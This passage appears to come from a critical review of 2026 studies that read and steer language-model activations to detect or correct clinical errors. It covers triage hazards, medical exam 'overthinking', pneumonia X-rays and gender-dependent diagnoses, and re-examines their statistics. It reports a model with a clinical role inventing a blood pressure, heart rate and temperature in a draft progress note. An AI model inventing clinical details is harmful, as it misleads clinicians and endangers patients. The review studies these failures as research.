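| No role against wrong role | 50 to 20 for no role | 64.3% (p = 0.022) | 77.8% (p = 0.001) |
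| Matching role against wrong role | 36 to 24 for matching role | 53.3% (p = 0.70) | 66.7% (p = 0.099) |
| No role against matching role | 41 to 23 for no role | 48.4% (p = 0.90) | 54.5% (p = 0.73) |
| All | – | 55.7% (p = 0.13) | 66.0% (p = 0.002) |

In the quarter of judgements where the two scores differed most, agreement was 76 percent (38 of 50). The researchers conclude that stronger use of the relevant concept predicts which answer clinicians prefer.

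The planned test does not support this conclusion. The researchers planned to measure agreement over all judgements except ties, and separately by type of comparison. Overall, the score agreed with the clinicians on 108 of 194 judgements, which could easily be chance. The researchers had stored the gap for every pair in advance, but their list of planned analyses does not include splitting the judgements by gap size, so the 66 and 76 percent figures are exploratory. In the half with smaller gaps, the score agreed with the clinicians only 45 percent of the time.

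The p-values also assume that the judgements are independent, but both raters judged the same pairs, and the three pairs in a case share answers. If the 50 judgements in the top quarter came from 25 pairs on which both raters agreed, counting each pair once would give 19 of 25, with a p-value of about 0.015 instead of 0.0003.

A rule that ignores the activations and ranks a matching role above no role, and no role above a wrong one, would have agreed with 109 of the 194 choices, one more than the score did. The gaps were largest between answers with no role and answers with a wrong role, and clinicians preferred no role in 71 percent of those pairs. The top quarter probably contains many of them, so the rise in agreement with gap size may partly mean that a wrong role makes answers worse. The researchers argue against this because agreement rose within each type of comparison, but those subsets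 have only 30 to 36 judgements each.

The score may also have tracked the words in the answers. One rater placed a wrong-role answer about a knee replacement last because it brought in haematology for no reason. Text about blood contains fewer musculoskeletal words, which would lower the score whether or not the model used the concept to reason. The researchers also read the score at the layer where the chapters were most readable, far from layer 54, where steering worked best. The musculoskeletal chapter has the wrong codes in the printed list, so if the notes were in fact sorted by those codes, the score tracked congenital anomalies instead.

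It is hard to tell what clinicians prefer from two raters, one of them a student. When both chose a winner, they chose the same one in 59 of 87 pairs (68 percent). The paper reports a kappa of 0.43 as moderate agreement, but that value is probably too high. Raters who choose evenly among three options agree by chance a third of the time, so the two raters' raw agreement of 58 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37, or less if they chose some options more often than others. Results from one specialty and one model are also weak evidence about the other 16 chapters.

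The preference for no role over the matching role (p = 0.033) is more surprising, because the matching role had improved accuracy on the multiple-choice question. It came mainly from the student, who preferred no role by 22 to 10, while the resident did so by 19 to 13. Results from other studies of medical roles are mixed. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had a language model grade answers to 1,140 questions on a five-point scale. A fitting expert role raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the clarity score from 4.90 to 4.55. Scores barely changed overall and rose slightly in medicine (4.39 to 4.46). In the study by Abdullahi and colleagues, three clinicians mostly preferred medical roles on safety questions, but they saw only cases on which three language models agreed.

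The raters' comments suggest why the role made the results worse here. Asked to draft a progress note from a ward recording, the model with the matching role invented a blood pressure, a heart rate and a temperature. A chapter score cannot detect this, because an orthopaedic note still counts as orthopaedic when its vital signs are invented. Obeso and colleagues built probes to detect such inventions. On HealthBench answers, their plain linear probes had an AUC of 0.86 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 in Llama 3.3 70B. They caught 58 and 65 percent of invented details, respectively, while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the genuine ones.

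## Why do readable signals often fail to correct clinical errors?

A probe that flags an invented blood pressure can warn a reader, but the invented number stays in the answer. Several studies from 2026 tried to use readable signals to correct a model's errors in triage, medical exam questions and chest X-rays. Most of these corrections introduced about as many errors as they fixed, or worked no better than a control unrelated to the disease. The failures have several causes, and the headline figures overstated how strong or how clinical some of the signals were.

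### Missed hazards in triage

*Interpretability without actionability* reports the widest gap between the signals that can be read inside a model and the answers it gives. The researchers collected 400 patient vignettes and messages, and physicians labelled 144 as hazards and 256 as benign. Hazards included severe allergic reactions, dangerous drug combinations and breaches of privacy. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct wrote a free-text recommendation for each case. It flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 percent (47 percent on the physician-written cases alone), and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases.

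A logistic probe on the model's activations, averaged over the tokens of each case, separated hazards from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982 at layer 23. The researchers subtract 45.1 percent from 98.2 percent and report a gap of 53 points, but accuracy allows a more direct comparison. The probe classified 96 percent of cases correctly, while the model's answers were correct for 70 percent.

#### What the probe may be detecting

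A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Labelling every physician-written case a hazard, regardless of its medical content, would give an AUC of 0.83 and be right 80 percent of the time, more often than Qwen's answers were.

The researchers don't report the AUC within each source, but the overall AUC of 0.982 sets rough lower limits. It means that the probe misranks about 660 of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case. The physician-written cases make up 8,976 pairs. Even if all the errors were among them, the AUC there would still be about 0.93, so the source alone can't explain the probe's success. The real messages make up only 2,256 pairs, so the AUC there could be as low as 0.71, and they include only 12 hazards.

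Vocabulary could explain much of the rest. The probe already had an AUC of 0.964 at layer 0, where the vectors still mostly reflect individual words, and its AUC was at least 0.95 at every layer. Without a comparison to a classifier trained on word counts, the result doesn't show that the model had identified which patients were in danger.

#### Missed hazards or unlisted phrases?

The researchers scored the answers by searching for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". The prompt told the model that a care coordinator had shared the case, so a natural reply is "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list. With a looser set of phrases, Qwen was credited with catching 73 percent of hazards instead of 45 percent. Wording was therefore part of the reason that at least 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed were scored that way.

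This also affects the correction attempts, because the researchers computed their steering direction from the same labels. The direction from "missed" to "caught" hazards will partly reflect a difference in how advice is phrased.

#### Four attempts at correction

The researchers tried four methods. In Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, they overwrote the scores of the 20 concepts most closely linked to each kind of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and set the 20 features most closely linked to hazards to their average strength in cases where the model caught the hazard. The other two methods added a vector to Qwen's activation at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The vector was the layer's average activation for caught hazards minus its average for missed ones. The researchers call the layer-22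 version activation patching, but it copies nothing from another run, so it is the same method applied one layer earlier.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost | Net | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 | – |
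| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | – |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 5 | – | – | +10 | 3 corrected, 9 lost |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | not run |

The Steerling result looks like noise. The best setting switched the hazard concepts off, the opposite of what should help, and switching off random concepts did about as well. The researchers drew the model's original answers with random sampling. A second run that only drew new answers at the same 36 percent detection rate would correct 36 percent of the missed hazards and miss 64 percent of those the model had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 31 percent of the missed hazards and lost 62 percent of the caught ones.

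The experiment was a poor test of SAE steering. The researchers trained the SAE's 16,384 features on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per feature, all from the same 400 cases. On average 1,455 features were active on each token, compared with a limit of 50 or 100 in the released Qwen dictionaries, so the code was hardly sparse. Steering with the hazard features, at normal or double strength, changed none of the 144 hazard outcomes, and neither did steering with random features. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But adding a random vector of length one at layer 23 changed 14 outcomes, so the SAE edit may never have reached the model. Steering a behaviour that is known to respond, such as refusing a request, would have settled this.

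Adding the vector at strength 5 helped the model catch 10 more hazards, while adding a random vector made it catch 6 fewer. The gain was still growing at the largest strength tested, so a stronger push might have done better. However, the researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they used to compute it, and they did not report outcomes for the 256 benign cases. A push that makes the model recommend urgent care more often would correct missed hazards but also raise false alarms in those cases.

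The vector also ran from missed to caught hazards, while the probe's success depended on the direction from benign cases to hazards. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.50. Apart from the doubtful SAE edit, the study never pushed Qwen along the direction from benign cases to hazards. It therefore shows that one related direction corrects few errors, but not that near-perfect internal knowledge can't be used.

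### "Overthinking" in medical exam questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors that should be easier to correct, because the model usually answers the same question correctly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, with random sampling. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled any wrong answers longer than 200 tokens as "overthinking". Over 99 percent of wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right. It covered 31 percent of all wrong answers.

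A probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy. Two-thirds of the sample were other errors, so always guessing "other" would have been 66.7 percent accurate. The probe caught only 34 percent of the overthinking cases. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 62.3 percent, although the paper's abstract gives 71.6 percent as the balanced figure. Before the model began its answer, balanced accuracy was 54.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The signal is therefore much weaker than the one for triage hazards, and most of it appears only after the model has written its reasoning.

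#### Twenty-nine steering settings

Liu then steered the model on 1,273 test questions with 29 settings. The settings included differences of means, probe weights, steering at up to five layers at once, combinations of up to five directions, and directions computed at the end of the question. None significantly improved accuracy. Liu describes all the changes as near zero, but seven settings significantly lowered accuracy. The worst, steering along the direction that all types of error had in common, lowered it by 12.1 points.

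The steering was strong enough for a fair test, changing 38 to 56 percent of the answers across the three conditions that Liu examined in full text. One setting corrected about 142 wrong answers but made about 144 right ones wrong, a net change of −0.2 points. Steering did not help more on questions where the probe was more confident (correlation −0.002).

To check that the code worked, Liu steered the same model towards refusing requests. The model refused 4 of 50 borderline requests without steering and up to 9 with it. Steering it away from refusal changed little.

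#### What erasing the direction did

Liu also tried concept erasure, by subtracting each activation's component along the overthinking direction d, a unit vector:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

Because d points from one group's average to the other's, the two groups have the same average after the subtraction. The best weights for a logistic probe are then zero, so it can't distinguish the groups.

Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (131 wrong answers became correct and 177 correct answers became wrong, p = 0.010). On a subset of 300 questions, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and lowered it by 2.0 at worst. Liu concludes that the direction overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer, but acknowledges that the data fit equally well if the direction is itself a necessary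 part of correct reasoning.

The random directions may not be a fair comparison, however. Erasing a direction sets the activation's projection onto it to zero, which may be far from the projection's usual value. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for only about a sixty-fourth of an activation's length, so erasing it barely changes the activation. The direction between two group averages could account for far more, in which case part of the damage would come from the size of the change. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes the same linear information while changing the activations as little as possible. Liu's abstract names LEACE, but according to a footnote, the study did not use its full formula. A variant that took account of the variation within groups did less damage (−2.1 points, p = 0.12).

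#### The overlap argument

Liu measures overlap with a specificity ratio. For a vector v and a shared direction s of length one, it is the part of v that does not lie along s:

specificity = ‖v − (v · s) s‖² / ‖v‖²

Liu computed s by averaging three vectors, one each for wrong facts, faulty logic and overthinking. Each vector runs from the average activation for that type of error to the average for right answers. The ratio is 0 when v lies along s and 1 when it is at right angles to s. The overthinking vector had a ratio of 0.119, which puts it about 20 degrees from s, with 88 percent of its squared length along s. The refusal direction had a ratio of 0.999, so it was almost at right angles to s. Liu argues that refusal can be steered because its direction is separate from everything else, while steering against overthinking also disturbs whatever shares its direction.

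The comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the overthinking vector is one of the three that make up s and the refusal vector is not. Even three vectors at right angles would each score only 0.667 against their average. When Liu included refusal as a fourth vector, the refusal ratio fell to 0.851 and the overthinking ratio rose to 0.335. The refusal ratio was still higher, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of about 8.

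The shared direction runs from wrong answers to right ones, so it also isn't a direction for medical reasoning. A low ratio shows that overthinking errors look much like other errors. Only the damage from steering and erasure suggests that the model depends on this direction, and that evidence has the weakness described above. Only two cases support the idea that specificity predicts steerability, and in one of them the effect appeared in a handful of requests.

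Liu also trained a small neural network to test whether a more flexible edit could avoid the overlap. The network learned to move overthinking activations towards the average for right answers and leave activations that were already right alone. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points (140 corrected, 104 broken, p = 0.025). This only weakly supports the overlap argument, because the unsteered model's accuracy varied by a similar amount between runs, from 64.0 to 67.4 percent.

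### Pneumonia vectors that move the cut-off

In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) tested steering on three open models that read chest X-rays. They asked each model whether the patient had pneumonia and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". The test set had 624 X-rays of children, 390 with pneumonia and 234 without.

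One vector came from 30 statements that a patient has pneumonia and 30 that a patient does not. Another came from 30 X-rays showing pneumonia and 30 without it. A third, unrelated to any disease, was the difference between 30 affirmative and 30 negative prompts, so it pushed the model towards saying yes.

MedGemma 1.5 4B already ranked the X-rays well, but it answered "No" too readily at the standard cut-off. Steering with the text vector raised its F1 score at that cut-off from 0.576 to 0.868, and the image vector raised it to 0.859, but the answer-bias vector raised it more, to 0.873. The gain disappeared once the researchers used separate images to choose a suitable cut-off for each condition.

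| Model, F1 with a chosen cut-off | No steering | Text vector | Image vector | Answer-bias vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| CheXOne-3B | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.807 |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 0.769 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.798 |

The researchers also added 20 random vectors at the same layer and strength. At the standard cut-off, all three CheXOne vectors and two of the three MedGemma vectors scored within or near the range of the random vectors. The MedGemma text vector did better than the random ones, but it gave no improvement at the correct cut-off.

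NV-Reason is the exception, since both pneumonia vectors improved its F1 score with confidence intervals above zero. But the unsteered model's F1 score was 0.769, the same as that of a rule that calls every X-ray in this test set pneumonia. The unsteered model also gave almost no probability to either "Yes" or "No", so part of the gain came from getting it to answer in the required form, as Farina and colleagues acknowledge.

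The image vector had the best F1 score but ranked the X-rays less well than the answer-bias and text vectors. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no cut-off, was 0.864, against 0.886 for the answer-bias vector and 0.916 for the text vector. The text vector is therefore the study's best evidence that steering can add information about the disease.

### Answers that depend on the format

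If a model processes a case correctly but fails to turn the result into an answer, changing the answer format should change its errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found this in triage, though the better format differed between models. Gemma 3 4B chose an acceptable level of urgency for 55 percent of 60 cases when it had to pick a letter and for 72 percent when it wrote freely. The larger Gemma 3 12B did so for 82 percent with letters and 72 percent when writing freely.

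The 4-billion-parameter model's extra mistakes followed a pattern. In 14 cases it picked "see a doctor in a few weeks" when the right answer was within 24 to 48 hours, and in 13 of the 14 its free-text answer gave the right urgency. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised its accuracy to 70 percent. The errors depended on the layout of the options, so they are weak evidence of how the model had understood the patient.

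Larger closed models are also sensitive to answer format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), three models chose the emergency option for a severe asthma case in 0 to 24 percent of attempts, but recommended the emergency department when they answered in their own words. In a second experiment in the paper, failures that occurred with free-text answers disappeared when the format was a forced choice.

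Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained a probe to recognise emergencies. It did worse at the last token before the answer than on the case itself. The table gives its AUC in both formats.

| Model | On the case (multiple choice) | Last token before the answer (multiple choice) | Last token before the answer (free text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
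| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The drop in the urgency signal at the last token is about as large in free text as in multiple choice, so it can't explain why the two formats give different answers. Qwen3-8B must also have kept some information about urgency, because it still picked an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases. Either later layers brought that information to the last token, or it was already there in a form that the probe missed. The probe used SAE features from one layer, where Qwen's dictionary had a reconstruction error of about 34 percent. It also compared the response at a single token with the strongest response anywhere in the case, so the case would tend to score higher. Editing features linked to the difference in format changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

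### Correcting the answer scores instead

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, report more success by adjusting the scores for "Yes" and "No" rather than the activations. They targeted errors caused by irrelevant details. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether a discharge summary showed each of 16 diseases, and stated the patient's gender in the question. Changing only the stated gender changed the answer for 10 percent of summaries when the disease was gout and 54 percent when it was high blood pressure.

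The method reads the model's preference at each layer by multiplying the activation with the stored vectors for "Yes" and "No", a technique known as the logit lens. Call the gap between the two scores m, with positive values favouring "Yes". The method compares m at an early layer, where the model first settles on an answer, with m at the last layer:

- If both favour the same answer and the gap has grown by more than 0.5, it pushes further towards that answer.
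- If both favour "Yes" but the gap has not grown that much, it pushes towards "No".
- Otherwise it changes nothing.

The push changes the final gap by 2 × α × (early gap), where α is the strength of the push, set to 0.5 for Llama. For example, with an early gap of 1.2 and a final gap of 3.0, the push raises the final gap to 4.2. If the final gap is instead 1.5, the preference has hardly grown, and the push lowers the final gap to 0.3.

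The method corrected 17.7 percent of the errors and broke 1.3 percent of the right answers. Because right answers were far more common than errors, it made roughly 400 corrections and 200 new errors among about 17,000 predictions, raising accuracy by a little over one percentage point. On the part of the data where the researchers could compare the two methods, this one gained 146 answers and standard activation steering gained 3. Adding the same bias to every document made the results worse at every strength, so the gain did not come from a general shift towards "Yes" or "No". The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1 to 21.5 percent overall, and from 53.5 to 38.0 percent for high blood pressure.

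Many of the corrections may have made the model give the answer it already favoured, which is useful but doesn't involve any new use of clinical information. Pushing further towards the leading answer can't change which answer leads. At the strength used for Llama, pushing against "Yes" changes the leader only when the preference weakened between the two layers. Sakib and colleagues explain that in most of the errors with a growing preference, the scores favoured the right answer and the model wrote something else. That can happen if the model samples its answers at random, or if it replies "Questionable", which the prompt allowed.

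The method helped overall but did net harm on 5 of the 16 diseases. It also helped on Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B, gaining 178 and 414 answers. It needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it can't correct a free-text assessment.

### Which explanation fits which result

Confounding most likely explains part of the triage result. If a probe detects a case's source or vocabulary, there is no reason to expect steering along its direction to improve a medical judgement. The same explanation fits the direction for evidence strength, which predicted grades worse than word counts did and steered no better than random vectors. Confounding can explain why steering failed to correct the errors in the answers, but not why those errors occurred.

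Liu attributes the overthinking errors to shared directions, and the harm from the stronger pushes is consistent with that explanation. A simpler possible explanation is the timing of the signal. The probe uses an activation from the end of a finished answer, after any mistake has been made, but Liu applies the resulting vector from the beginning. The direction may therefore reflect how an answer turned out without being able to change the outcome. In one follow-up test, steering only the first half of the answer lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, compared with 7.0 for steering only the second half.

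Adding a single direction may also change too little of the model's state to alter its behavior. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied a model whose next action a probe could predict from its reasoning. Adding the direction for a different action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same as adding a random vector. Replacing the model's whole state over 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another run produced it in 20.8 percent.

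In the triage study, the researchers may have steered at the wrong layer or strength. They tried only one layer for each vector, and the gain was still rising at the end of the range. They chose layer 23 because the probe did best there, but the best layer for reading a concept is often not the best one for steering. This explanation fits the overthinking study less well, because Liu tried several layers and steering changed a large share of the answers without improving them.

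Some results fit the explanation that the signal is lost at the output, because changing the format, cut-off or answer score repaired errors while the case stayed the same. These include Gemma 3 4B's triage letters, MedGemma's pneumonia answers and the corrections by Sakib and colleagues. II-Medical-8B also fits, as it gave the same letter for nearly every note although the notes could be told apart from its activations. Such errors are the easiest to correct, but a correction close to the output can seem more related to clinical meaning than it is. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) kept each steering vector fixed and changed which answer code stood for which meaning. At late layers, steering tended to favour the same code even when its meaning changed, although this varied between models and tasks.

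### Using a signal without steering

A signal that can't correct an answer can still help predict whether it is wrong. Liu trained a second probe to predict whether a finished answer was right. On the test questions its AUC was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on the model's own probabilities. When the 40 percent of answers with the lowest probe scores were withheld, accuracy on the rest was 72.3 percent, 5.5 points higher than on all answers. However, about 59 percent of the withheld answers were right.

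Asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer reached 72.7 percent accuracy without withholding any answers, but took ten times as much computation. The probe is more attractive when a hospital can run the model only a few times per question. Choosing the best of three answers with the probe gave 70.6 percent, against 69.2 percent for a majority vote of three, although that difference could be due to chance.

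The triage probe could serve as an independent alarm in the same way, as its researchers suggest, but it would first need testing on real messages. Hazards made up 6 percent of the real messages. If the probe's AUC on these messages were 0.71, the lowest value consistent with the published figure, a cut-off that caught 80 percent of the hazards would also flag about half of the harmless messages.
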